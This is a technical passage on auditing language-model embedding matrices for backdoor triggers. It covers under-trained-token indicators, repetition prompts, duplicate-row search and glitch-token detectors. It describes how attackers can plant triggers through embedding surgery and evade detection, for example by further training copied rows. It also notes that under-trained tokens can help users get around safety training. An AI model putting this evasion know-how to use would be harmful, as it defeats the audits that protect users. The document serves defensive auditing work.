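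The indicator also depends on how the developer applied weight decay. The software behind GPT-NeoX and Pythia applies it only to rows that the current batch uses, so unused rows keep their starting length. Land and Bartolo found that low length was still a good predictor of under-trained tokens in these models. For the first version of OLMo, which had no weight decay, they needed the output matrix instead. OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay to embeddings, and the input rows of its untrained tokens have lengths near zero.

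### Distance from known unused tokens

Row length is unreliable in a tied model, so Land and Bartolo instead look for the direction in which training pushes all absent tokens. They start with a set $R$ of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as reserved tokens, padding rows or invalid bytes, and average their output rows:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} e_i$$

They then sort all tokens by the cosine distance between their rows and this average. Those closest to $u$ are the candidates.

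Suppose $u$ is (−3, 1, 0). A token with the row (−2.8, 1.1, 0.2) has a cosine distance of 0.004 from $u$ and goes to the top of the list. A token with the row (1, 2, 2) has a distance of 1.11 and goes far down. The lengths of the rows don't affect the ranking.

The shared direction probably has a function in the model. As a working hypothesis, Land and Bartolo suggest that the model learns a constant component in its final vector that gives a very low score to every row with the matching component. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, so a score 10 points lower makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. One shared direction could therefore suppress thousands of useless tokens in any context.

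The method depends on a trustworthy reference set, which someone has to choose by hand. A reference row that an attacker has overwritten would shift the set's average. The shift hardly matters with 243 padding rows, but MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has only three. The auditor can guard against this by first comparing the reference rows with one another. In Qwen3.8-27B, the typical input length of the padding rows is 0.228 and 99% of them are below 0.233, so an overwritten row would probably stand out.

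A developer can prepare the reference set before training by adding a few dummy tokens that never occur in the training data. Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) did this in *MUTANT* when they compared two tokenizers for Indian languages. They trained a model of about a billion parameters with tied embeddings for each tokenizer, averaged the dummy tokens' embedding rows, and took the 10 to 400 tokens with the smallest cosine distance to that average.

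The two vocabularies shared their first 180,000 tokens and differed in the last 20,000. MUTANT's tokenizer used those for frequent multi-word phrases, while the comparison tokenizer continued to learn parts of words. Far fewer of MUTANT's added tokens than the comparison tokenizer's were close to the dummy average. Rana and colleagues don't report testing the candidates with prompts, so their counts measure how many rows resemble unused ones, not how the model handles those tokens. Someone who audits a finished model can't add dummy tokens afterwards, because the dummies must be updated alongside the real tokens throughout training.

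More elaborate versions of the distance make little difference. Land and Bartolo also tried subtracting the average row of the whole matrix, removing the strongest common direction, and measuring straight-line distance instead of cosine distance. In Gemma 2B, an open Google model with unusually similar rows, the number of tokens they confirmed with prompts ranged from 2,889 to 3,310 across methods. In GPT-2 Medium, it was 49 with every method. Other detectors, such as GlitchHunter, described in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), look for clusters of rows and need no reference set.

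### Confirming candidates with repetition prompts

Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo take the 2% of tokens that look most under-trained and test whether the model can repeat them. They leave out partial UTF-8 sequences and unreachable tokens, which don't fit into an automatic text prompt. The test uses three prompts that make repetition by far the most likely continuation:

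- A device repeats its input exactly, and the prompt shows many identical trials with the token.
- An assistant explains what phrases mean and starts each answer by quoting the phrase.
- The token appears several times in a row, and the model has to continue the series.

The model generates three tokens after each prompt. Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives the tested token at any of these nine positions, and they count the token as confirmed if that probability is below 1%. The criterion is strict because a normal token would get a high probability on such prompts, and they accept that it misses some tokens that cause trouble elsewhere.

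They checked the 2% cut-off on OLMo v1.7 by also running the prompts on almost the entire vocabulary. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 met the criterion. Among the 993 tokens that input row length ranked as most suspicious, 175 did. This gives

$$\text{recall} = \frac{175}{191} \approx 92\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{175}{993} \approx 18\%$$

Recall is the share of all confirmed tokens that are on the shortlist, and precision is the share of shortlisted tokens that are confirmed by prompting. Land and Bartolo's summary table gives 178 confirmed tokens for the same model instead of 175. They don't explain the difference, but 178 is also their count for cosine distance after subtracting the average row. With 178, recall would be 93% and precision still 18%.

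The precision is only 18% largely because the shortlist is long. Only 191 tokens in the vocabulary meet the criterion, so even a perfect ranking would reach 19% in a list of 993. A random list would reach 0.4%. Testing the shortlist takes about 3,000 prompts instead of almost 150,000, but it misses 16 tokens that meet the criterion.

Both figures measure success at finding tokens that the model can't repeat. They don't show how many poisoned tokens the shortlist would contain, because OLMo had no known poisoned tokens.

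A well-trained token can also fail the prompts. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a marker that opens every text. Its row shows that the model saw it often, but the model's probability of producing it never exceeded about one in 100 million. The marker occurs only in inputs, so the model never learned to write it. Other tokens fail because the model habitually translates a foreign word into English or drops the space in front of a token. An auditor should therefore list the row measurement and the prompt result in separate columns.

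### Why the number varies between models

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in all the models they tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The extremes are far apart, as these examples show:

| Model | Source of the tokenizer | Confirmed of tested | Share of shortlist | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training data | 10 of 993 | 1% | 0.02% |
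| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 | 18% | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 | 7% | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 | 20% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended OpenAI tokenizer | 556 of 2,540 | 22% | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 800 of 5,117 | 16% | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 3,161 of 5,117 | 62% | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended OpenAI tokenizer | 2,450 of 2,966 | 83% | 1.62% |

Tokens end up under-trained mainly because the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use practically the same vocabulary, but OLMo's training data differ from the tokenizer's, and OLMo has eighteen times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-J likewise reuses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training data and has three times as many as GPT-2 XL. One of them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known example of a token that makes models behave strangely.

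A single document can create such tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the tokenizer of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, to one file in its published training data that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be. An attacker might also be able to obtain a convenient trigger by planting a repetitive document in a tokenizer's training data, though Land and Bartolo don't test that.

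A larger vocabulary also has more room for rare entries. Qwen1.5 extended a tokenizer of about 100,000 tokens with many more, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that nobody uses in normal text.

Vocabulary size and data can't explain everything, however. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but the smaller model has four times as many confirmed tokens. The repetition test measures a model's behavior, and a small model may be worse at copying rare tokens. Differences in training may also contribute. A list of confirmed tokens for one model may therefore not apply to another with the same tokenizer.

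The figures for Gemma 2B and Qwen1.5 are probably too low. When the prompts confirm 62% or 83% of a shortlist, more under-trained tokens are likely to be just below the cut-off. The auditor should then extend the list until confirmations become rare.

### Measurements on newer models

The newer measurements use other methods, so they don't show whether the rates have changed since 2024. In the widest test so far, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) checked every vocabulary entry of ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.7-Flash, as well as older ones such as Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three.

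On average, 14.9% of the vocabulary failed. The rate was 17.2% for Llama-3.1-8B (22,026 tokens) and 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B (29,451 tokens). These rates are much higher than Land and Bartolo's because the test is broader. Llama 3 8B, which also has 128,256 tokens, had 556 confirmed tokens, about a fortieth of the number that failed in Llama-3.1-8B. A model can miscount the letters in a well-trained token, so most of the 22,026 tokens are unlikely to be under-trained in the narrower sense.

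In the same test, the 2026 Qwen model did better than the 2024 Llama model. But Qwen is also over three times as large and has a different tokenizer, so this comparison can't isolate an effect of time. Zhang and colleagues confirm that untrained rows still exist in 2026 models, but their findings cover only bytes, padding and reserved tokens and include no rate for ordinary vocabulary entries.

Glitch tokens evidently still occur. Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. How often they occur in other models matters little for an audit, because the auditor can run the row measurements and the repetition prompts on the model being audited.

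### Using the labels in a search for poisoning

Labelling can remove many false alarms at once. MiniCPM5-2B has 478 reserved tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found that they all have identical output rows. A search of the output matrix for exact copies would return 114,003 pairs from these tokens alone. In the input matrix, the same tokens have rows of zeros, for which cosine similarity is undefined. Once the auditor has labelled the tokens as reserved, the developer's treatment of unused entries is enough to explain these findings. The auditor can then list the tokens separately and search the remaining rows.

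The labels also allow a more specific check, which is to compare each row with others that have the same label. A padding row in Qwen3.8-27B should have an input length of about 0.23. If one had a length of 0.9, a search for unusual lengths across the whole matrix would miss it, because 0.9 is typical of ordinary tokens, but it would stand out among the other padding rows. A reserved token that an attacker chose as a trigger would stand out in the same way, because training its row makes it look more like an ordinary token and therefore less like the others with its label.

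Such an exception can still have a harmless cause. A developer may have given the reserved token a function during fine-tuning, or the training data may have contained its name as plain text. Some repairs also change rows on purpose, such as GlitchEdit, an earlier method described by Tang and colleagues that rewrites the embeddings of glitch tokens so that the model handles them properly. Extending a vocabulary also leaves visible traces. Land and Bartolo saw this in Rakuten 7B, which added Japanese tokens to an existing model. The new tokens formed a separate group in their measurements. An auditor should look for documentation of such changes before treating an exception as a sign of tampering.

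Rare tokens that users can type need more caution, because even harmless leftovers have the properties of a good trigger. Like the letter pairs Kurita and colleagues used, they seldom occur in ordinary text or fine-tuning data, so a backdoor tied to one is unlikely to be set off by accident or trained away. Being a leftover fragment explains why a token is rare, but not why its row would have the direction of a word of praise or would have moved during fine-tuning.

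An auditor therefore has more reason to excuse a token if text can't select it. If the tokenizer is unmodified, nobody can trigger a backdoor in a padding row by typing. A fragment such as "rastructure", which Tang and colleagues found among the glitch tokens of Qwen3.8-27B, is easy to type, though it hardly ever occurs outside "Infrastructure". Reserved tokens belong with the fragments if the tokenizer accepts their names as plain text, and otherwise with the padding rows.

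A reachable token also stays on the list if its row appears untouched. The row suggests that nobody trained the token as a trigger, but an attacker may have trained later layers to react to it. An attacker can also plant a token whose row looks trained, which neither indicator would flag. Land and Bartolo warn that, even without an attacker, under-trained tokens can help users get around a model's safety training by pushing the model outside the range of inputs it has learned to handle. These tokens are worth reporting to the developer even if the search finds no poisoning.

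## Searching for duplicate and near-duplicate rows

Once every token has a label, the auditor can search the matrix for duplicate and near-duplicate rows. Exact duplicates take seconds to find. Near-duplicates take more work because the search has to compare every pair of rows, but one graphics processor can do this even for a large vocabulary. Explaining the matches is harder, since a healthy model can contain hundreds of identical rows.

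### From a matrix to a list of groups

The search has six steps:

1. Hash every row. A hash function turns the row's bytes into a short number, and identical rows always have the same number. Compare rows with equal numbers byte by byte to confirm the match.
2. Subtract the average row from every row.
3. Divide every row by its length, so that the dot product of two rows is their cosine similarity.
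4. Multiply a block of, say, 1,024 rows by the whole matrix, keep the pairs above a chosen threshold, and go on to the next block.
5. Link the pairs into groups. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one group.
6. Compare the labels and the text of the tokens in each group.

Hashing finds only rows whose bytes are identical. Floating-point positive and negative zero are equal but have different bytes, so the auditor should convert one into the other first. Rounding can make two rows that differ slightly in a 16-bit version of a model identical in a 4-bit version, so the search should use the most precise version available.

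Subtracting the average row can mislead the auditor about very short rows. Suppose that two unused rows have length $s$ and point in unrelated directions, and that the average row has length $m$ and is at right angles to both. Their raw cosine is 0, but after the subtraction it is

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

With $s = 0.02$ and $m = 0.1$, this gives 0.96. The two rows look like near-duplicates because both now consist mostly of the subtracted average. Subtraction can also hide real near-duplicates. Some developers use the average as a starting value for new tokens, and subtracting it from rows that are nearly equal to it leaves only their tiny differences from it, so two near-copies can have a cosine around 0. The auditor should therefore search the raw rows as well and record both cosines and the raw lengths for every pair.

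Linking similar rows into groups has a weakness too, because two rows that both match a third may not match each other. At a threshold of 0.9, A and C can both match B even if the cosine similarity between A and C is only 0.62. A long chain of matches can put unrelated rows in the same group. Listing the lowest pairwise similarity in each group shows whether all its members are close to each other or some are connected only through a chain.

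For the text comparison, the auditor can convert each token to lowercase and remove leading spaces and plural endings, which reduces "now", "Now" and " now" to the same word. Similar rows are unsurprising for tokens that reduce to the same word, but identical rows still need an explanation, because training adjusts each token's row separately and two trained rows will practically never agree in all of several thousand numbers.

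### What the search costs

Llama 3 8B has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{128{,}256 \times 128{,}255}{2} \approx 8.2 \text{ billion}$$

Comparing each pair takes 4,096 multiply-adds (each is one multiplication and one addition), or about 34 trillion for all pairs. A processor doing 10 trillion per second would take 3.4 seconds, and one doing 100 billion per second would take less than six minutes. The simple block method computes every pair twice, which doubles these times, and the additional search on raw rows doubles them again.

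Blocks are necessary because a full table of similarities would take up 66 GB of memory at four bytes per similarity, whereas a block of 1,024 rows needs about half a gigabyte.

The work of comparing every pair of rows grows with the square of the vocabulary size. Gemma 3 27B has 262,144 rows of 5,376 numbers, and comparing them takes about 185 trillion multiply-adds. That is 5.5 times as many as for Llama 3 8B, but still a small job for a graphics processor.

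Approximate search saves time by comparing only rows that are likely to match, but it can miss some pairs. One method draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a row is on. Two rows with a cosine of 0.95 have a 0.90 probability of being on the same side of a random plane, compared with 0.5 for rows at right angles. If the search compares only rows that agree on all of 16 planes, it finds 18% of the pairs at 0.95. Repeating the search with 20 fresh sets of planes raises the share to 98%.

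If unrelated rows were roughly at right angles, this approximate search would take about 180 billion multiply-adds for Llama 3 8B, nearly 200 times fewer than the exact search. Real rows cluster, so the saving would be smaller. For a single model, saving a few seconds doesn't justify missing 2% of the close pairs. Approximate search becomes worthwhile when an auditor has to screen thousands of published models or has only a slow processor. It is never needed for finding exact copies, because hashing finds them by reading each row once.

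### How similar the rows of related tokens are

A search for near-duplicate rows would be useless if every pair of tokens like "now" and "Now" had almost the same row. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) measured how similar the rows in such pairs are in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*. They were studying training efficiency and didn't look for poisoning.

They first counted the near-duplicate tokens in the vocabularies of well-known models, treating tokens as equivalent if they differed only in spaces, capital letters or a plural "s":

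| Vocabulary | Approximate size | Spaces | Capitals | Plurals | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100,000 | 19% | 24% | 9% | 43% |
| Claude 2.1 | 65,000 | 25% | 23% | 9% | 46% |
| Llama 1 and 2 | 32,000 | 17% | 31% | 22% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 32,000 | 15% | 32% | 23% | 37% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 21% | 20% | 7% | 39% |

Each percentage measures how much the vocabulary would shrink if each group of equivalent tokens were merged into one. The share of tokens that have at least one near-duplicate is higher, since merging "now" and "Now" removes only one of the two.

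Schäfer and colleagues then tested what happens to tokens that are perfectly interchangeable. They gave each of 16,000 tokens an artificial twin, and a coin flip decided which of the two the model saw at each occurrence in the training text. They trained a small GPT-2-style model, with 85 million non-embedding parameters, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. The twins' input rows started at random positions and ended with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. Frequent twins ended closer together than rare ones. When the coin was biased, the similarity depended mainly on how often the rarer twin occurred.

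The model treated the twins as similar but not as the same token. It needed about 17% more data to predict text as well as a model without twins, and the increase was similar for a model about three times as large. But what the model later learned with one twin carried over to the other. Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned it on a set of language tasks using only one twin of each pair, with the embeddings frozen. Its accuracy was 71% whether the test text used those twins or the others. An auditor who confirms that one token triggers a backdoor should therefore also test tokens with similar rows, because they may trigger it too.

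Natural near-duplicate tokens, which differed by a space, capitalization or a plural ending, were much less alike. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.4 for each type of difference. Merging them worsened predictions about as much as training on 5% to 10% less data, which suggests that the tokens differ in meaning or use. Adding a shared vector to mark the merged forms recovered most of the loss. Schäfer and colleagues inspected 100 random pairs that differed only by a space and found very similar meanings in 53. Many of the others had little in common. For example, " he" is a pronoun, while "he" without the space can be part of "breathe".

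The values 0.8 and 0.4 are not suitable thresholds for a large model because they come from one small model and one language. Schäfer and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their trends extend to the scale of modern models. Frequent twins had closer rows, so twins in a model trained on trillions of tokens might exceed 0.8. The cosines also depend on the direction that all rows share, which Schäfer and colleagues controlled for using random pairs.

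The comparison still helps to interpret a match. Tokens with similar spelling don't necessarily have nearly identical rows, and in this experiment even perfectly interchangeable tokens usually didn't. If an auditor finds a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 in a model where pairs like "now" and "Now" mostly score much lower, ordinary usage is unlikely to explain it. Such a pair deserves attention if the two texts are unrelated and neither token is under-trained.

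Kurita and colleagues, whose embedding surgery creates identical rows, measured how well the attack works but not whether a search finds the rows afterwards. Schäfer and colleagues had no poisoned rows to find. Neither study gives a precision or recall for duplicate search as a poisoning detector, so an auditor can't estimate the probability of tampering from a match.

### Harmless causes of matching rows

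Padding is the easiest cause to check, because the auditor only has to compare the number of rows with the number of tokens. On Hugging Face, yinanxu asked why a Qwen model had 151,936 rows for 151,851 tokens. According to the reply, the developers round the number of rows up to a multiple of 128 for speed and don't use the other 85. Qubitium asked the same about a model with 75 extra rows, in *Why is config.vocab_size != tokenizer.vocab_size?*, and learned that the extra rows also leave room for new special tokens. Padding can differ between models with the same vocabulary. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has more rows than smaller Qwen models because its developers trained it across many devices, according to a reply to Mikasaka in *Why 72B model has different vocab size comparing with other models?*

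These replies explain why the rows exist, but whether the rows match depends on how they started and what training did to them. The same is true of reserved tokens. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that training can pull the output rows of absent tokens together. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are two such rows before a training step and $w_i'$ and $w_j'$ are the same rows after it, then

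$$\|w_i' - w_j'\| \le (1 - \alpha\lambda + \alpha r^2 p)\,\|w_i - w_j\|$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength, $r$ is the maximum possible length of the model's final vector, and $p$ is the highest probability the model assigns to either token in any training example. The distance shrinks whenever $r^2p$ is smaller than $\lambda$. A model that has learned its data well assigns almost no probability to absent tokens, so $p$ is tiny and the rows keep getting closer.

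The proof covers gradient descent but not Adam, so Lazić and colleagues also trained small models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and left 100 tokens out of the data. The rows of the absent tokens again became much more similar to each other than the rows of the other tokens did, especially when the model normalised its final vector.

Large models show a weaker effect. Gemma 3 has 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. In the instruction-tuned versions, Lazić and colleagues measured these mean cosines:

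| Gemma 3 model | Unused tokens | Random used tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 0.24 | 0.01 |

In all four models, unused tokens are clearly more similar to each other than used tokens are, but the average unused pair would still fall below a similarity threshold of 0.9. Reserved rows are therefore not always near-duplicates, and their absence from the results is no cause for alarm.

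Fine-tuning can also bring the embeddings of rare tokens closer together. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of a closing HTML heading tag and a fragment of code punctuation rose from −0.044 in the pretrained version of Gemma 3 1B to 0.273 in the instruction-tuned version. Lazić and colleagues think it plausible that such tokens rarely or never appeared in the instruction data, but they couldn't verify this. A rise in similarity between unrelated tokens therefore doesn't prove an attack, though 0.273 is far too low to indicate a duplicate.

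Developers sometimes create exact copies on purpose when they add tokens to a finished model. Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, a 2021 post by John Hewitt, explains why. If a new row contains only tiny random numbers, its token has a score near zero. In some models, all other scores are strongly negative, so the new token gets nearly all the probability. When Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to GPT-2 this way, the model completed a sentence about dogs with "Aragorn" and "Frodo" over and over. Setting every new row to the average of the $n$ existing rows makes the new rows identical, but it prevents this problem by keeping each new token's probability below $1/n$.

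If a developer initializes several new tokens with the average of the existing rows, the tokens all start with identical rows. The `resize_token_embeddings` function in PyTorch's torchtune fine-tuning library does this by default. Published models can contain such copies too. In *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, imone replaced the zero rows of three chat markers with the average of the first 128,000 rows, because the zeros might cause errors in fine-tuning. The resulting model has three identical rows in each of its input and output matrices.

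Hewitt also offers a version that adds a little random noise, which produces near-duplicates instead. In his code, the noise is about 0.3% of the rows' normal spread. If the average row is 40% as long as a typical row, two noisy copies have a raw cosine above 0.9999. Subtracting the average row leaves only the noise, and their cosine can then be close to zero, so finding them requires the raw search.

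*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a method that sets each new token's row to the average of the rows for the pieces that previously spelled it. Most new tokens start with different rows, but tokens made of the same pieces in a different order start with the same row, because order doesn't affect an average. For example, a token made of "ta" and "ra" starts with the same row as one made of "ra" and "ta". An auditor can test for this by splitting the new tokens with the older tokenizer and recomputing the averages from the older matrix.

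Unused byte tokens can also form groups of near-duplicate rows. Land and Bartolo point out that tokenizers in the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families have a token for every byte value, including those for English letters and punctuation. Many of these are redundant because the tokenizer uses a normal token for the same character instead. Like the tokens for the thirteen invalid byte values, they are never the correct next token in training, so their output rows tend to resemble those of other unused tokens.

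### When the two matrices disagree

In an untied model, two tokens' rows can match in one matrix and differ in the other. A match only in the output matrix is typical of unused tokens. Their input rows get no gradient and so keep their different random directions, as *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) notes, while their output rows move together.

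Near-duplicate output rows can also occur for tokens that the model reads but never has to produce, such as markers at the start of a text. The input rows of these tokens are trained normally and become distinct. But because the tokens are never the correct prediction, their output rows are updated like those of tokens absent from the training data.

A match only in the input matrix is more suspicious if the tokens occur in normal text. Distinct output rows suggest that the model learned to produce each token in its own contexts, and training would normally have made the input rows distinct too. Someone may have overwritten the input rows after training, as embedding surgery would do in an untied model.

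A match in both the input and output matrices suggests that a developer gave the tokens a common starting value, as imone did. However, an attacker can copy output rows too, so the auditor should still look up the tokens' labels and history. This comparison isn't possible in tied models, which use one matrix for both input and output.

### Two groups compared

In a hypothetical untied model with 128,256 rows, an ordinary input row has a length of about 0.9. At a threshold of 0.9, the search returns two groups, one of 240 reserved tokens and one of four rare words that each have their own token.

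| Measurement | Reserved tokens | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 240 reserved tokens in consecutive positions | "gneiss", "oakum", "zeugma", "isinglass" |
| Pairs before grouping | 28,680 | 6 |
| Length of input rows | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Raw cosine of input rows | About 0 | 1 (exact copies) |
| Cosine of input rows after subtraction | 0.96 | 1 |
| Cosine of output rows after subtraction | 0.97 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
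| Closest input rows outside the group | Padding rows | "superb", "wonderful", "delightful" |
| Can a user type the tokens? | No | Yes |

Without grouping, the auditor would have to review 28,686 pairs, of which only six come from the rare words. Every measurement of the 240 reserved tokens fits a harmless explanation. Their input rows are short and point in unrelated directions, so the cosine of 0.96 comes from subtracting the average row. Their output rows are similar because the model never had to produce them. The auditor can record the group as unused and stop investigating it.

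None of the harmless causes fits the four words well. They are not padding or reserved tokens, and users can type them. Their distinct output rows suggest that they appeared in the training data, and training would have given them distinct input rows too. A developer who added the words later and gave them the average row would probably have done so in both matrices, and that row would have no special connection to words of praise. The average of ten positive words' rows would explain both that connection and why the shared row is shorter than usual.

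A shared row doesn't prove there is a backdoor. A developer may have made rare words share a row to save memory, or software may have damaged the matrix. The auditor should look for documentation, then insert each of the four words into ordinary test sentences to see whether the model's answers change in the same way. If they do, the shared row is a likely cause.

If the attacker had trained the model further after copying the rows, hashing would find nothing. The near-duplicate search would return the same group if the four rows still had cosines of 0.97, but would miss them if their cosines had fallen to 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 could add many ordinary pairs.

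The auditor should also count the reserved tokens. If the tokenizer lists 241 but the group has only 240 members, the auditor should examine the missing token. A search for duplicates wouldn't flag its row, because that row no longer resembles the others.

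## Finding clusters and outliers within one matrix

An auditor without a reference model can still look for rows that differ from the rest. Clustering methods sort the rows into groups, and outlier scores measure how far each row departs from a normal pattern. Researchers developed the detectors below to find glitch tokens, which make a model misbehave even though no attacker planted them. The experiments included no poisoned rows, so the detectors' success rates don't show how many poisoned rows they would find.

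### Odd tokens near the centre

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered glitch tokens in January 2023 while clustering the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used k-means, which divides the rows into a chosen number of groups and represents each group by its centroid, the average of its members. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports that most clusters had a recognisable theme, but the same odd tokens kept turning up among those closest to the centroids. These tokens were also the closest to the centroid of the whole 50,257-token vocabulary. Their first post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describes how such tokens cause a previously undocumented kind of failure in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

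A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post suspected that the clustering came from GPT-2's tied embeddings, in which the rows of tokens that never occur end up together. In an untied model, very short unused input rows are near the centre only if the mean of all the rows is short too. The location of glitch tokens therefore depends on the model. An auditor who looked only for rows far from the centre would have missed the ones Rumbelow and Watkins found.

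### Clustering with GlitchHunter

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used this kind of clustering to build a detector called GlitchHunter. They first tested the vocabularies of seven models, which use three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens in total, on the same three tasks as Tang and colleagues (repetition, spelling and counting characters). They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed at least one task on it, and found 7,895. In a two-dimensional map of Llama-2-7B-chat's rows, most of the glitch tokens were close together.

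GlitchHunter uses this pattern to avoid testing every token:

1. Connect each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding matrix and give each connection a weight.
2. Divide this graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with strong connections inside and weak ones outside.
3. Test 5% of the tokens in each cluster on the model, and discard the clusters with no failures.
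4. Build a new graph from the remaining tokens, and repeat until the set stops shrinking.

If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between tokens $i$ and $j$, the weight of their connection is

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from token $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The method chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the token's 50 weights add up to $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. An isolated row is thus as firmly connected as one in a crowd, which helps to find groups but makes the method unsuitable for finding a single unusual row.

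The third step, which Li and colleagues call a hypothesis test, compares the share of failures with a threshold and uses no significance level. They set the threshold to zero, so a single failure apparently keeps a cluster in the search. Small samples can miss glitch tokens. If 20 of a cluster's 100 tokens are glitch tokens, a sample of five contains none of them 32% of the time, and the search then discards all 20.

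Li and colleagues evaluated GlitchHunter on eight open models: two sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 2, two generations of ChatGLM, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. Their vocabularies ranged from 32,000 to 130,344 tokens. The averages were:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random half of the vocabulary | 3.21% | 39.27% |
| Random half without common English words | 7.34% | 30.54% |
| The k-means cluster nearest the centre | 30.14% | 24.43% |
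| GlitchHunter | 99.44% | 63.20% |

GlitchHunter processed 73% less text than a test of the whole vocabulary. Its recall ranged from 45% on ChatGLM-6B to 80% on Vicuna 13B. Its precision was 100% on every model except ChatGLM2-6B, where it was 95.51%.

The near-perfect precision is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. A cluster kept because one token failed the test can still contain normal tokens, and the published pseudocode has no final step that tests each one. The random baseline is also odd, because a random half of the vocabulary should contain about half of the glitch tokens, not 39%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower precision on ChatGLM2-6B to more densely packed rows, but its vocabulary is half the size of its predecessor's and its rows have the same number of dimensions, which would normally make them sparser.

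The definition of a glitch token also covers common words. For example, the German word "wurden" is a glitch token for Llama-2-13B-chat, which repeated it as "werden". Across three popular datasets of instructions and conversations, glitch tokens made up more than 2% of all tokens on average.

If a backdoor affects only film review labels, the model may still pass all three tasks, repeating, spelling and counting the trigger correctly. GlitchHunter would then discard the trigger with the rest of its cluster.

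### Searching by uncertainty instead

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, object that GlitchHunter and the indicators of Land and Bartolo assume in advance what a glitch token's row looks like. A model with a different design may not have short or clustered rows for such tokens. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model uncertain when it has to repeat them. It measures the uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

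$$H(t) = -\sum_v P(v \mid t)\,\log P(v \mid t)$$

Here $t$ is the tested token and $v$ runs through the vocabulary. The entropy is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one continuation and high if it spreads the probability over many.

Computing the entropy for every token would be slow, so GlitchMiner starts from one token $t_0$ and estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours from the gradient $g$ at its row:

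$$\hat H(t) = H(t_0) + g \cdot (e_t - e_{t_0})$$

It then measures the actual entropy of the eight neighbours with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest value. Wu and colleagues confirm a token as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it with three different prompts.

They compared how many glitch tokens each method found among its first 2,000 candidates in ten models, including these four:

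| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of all ten models | 93.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

The objection is justified for some models. In Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral 7B, GlitchMiner found more than twice as many glitch tokens as the row measurements did. But the row measurements were slightly better for Qwen2.5 and found more among the first 1,000 candidates in Llama 3.1 (664 against 568). The row measurements are also simpler, since GlitchMiner needs gradients and repeated runs of the model. GlitchMiner also depends on the embedding matrix, because it moves between neighbouring rows.

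GlitchHunter's results are far worse here than in its own paper, which reports an average of about 1,494 correct detections in Llama-2-7B-chat. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since Wu and colleagues count only repetition failures, while Li and colleagues also count spelling and counting errors. Precision figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

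High entropy isn't a typical sign of a backdoor either. A successful trigger often makes the model more certain of the attacker's answer, so a search for uncertainty could miss it. Conversely, a strange answer to one token doesn't prove an attack. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the glitch token "fortawesome" led a model to describe a fort-building game, but the model correctly described an icon library when there was a space before "awesome".

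### Scores for individual rows

An outlier score lets the auditor rank single rows without running the model. Write $\mu$ for the average row. The simplest score is the distance from it:

$$D_i = \|e_i - \mu\|$$

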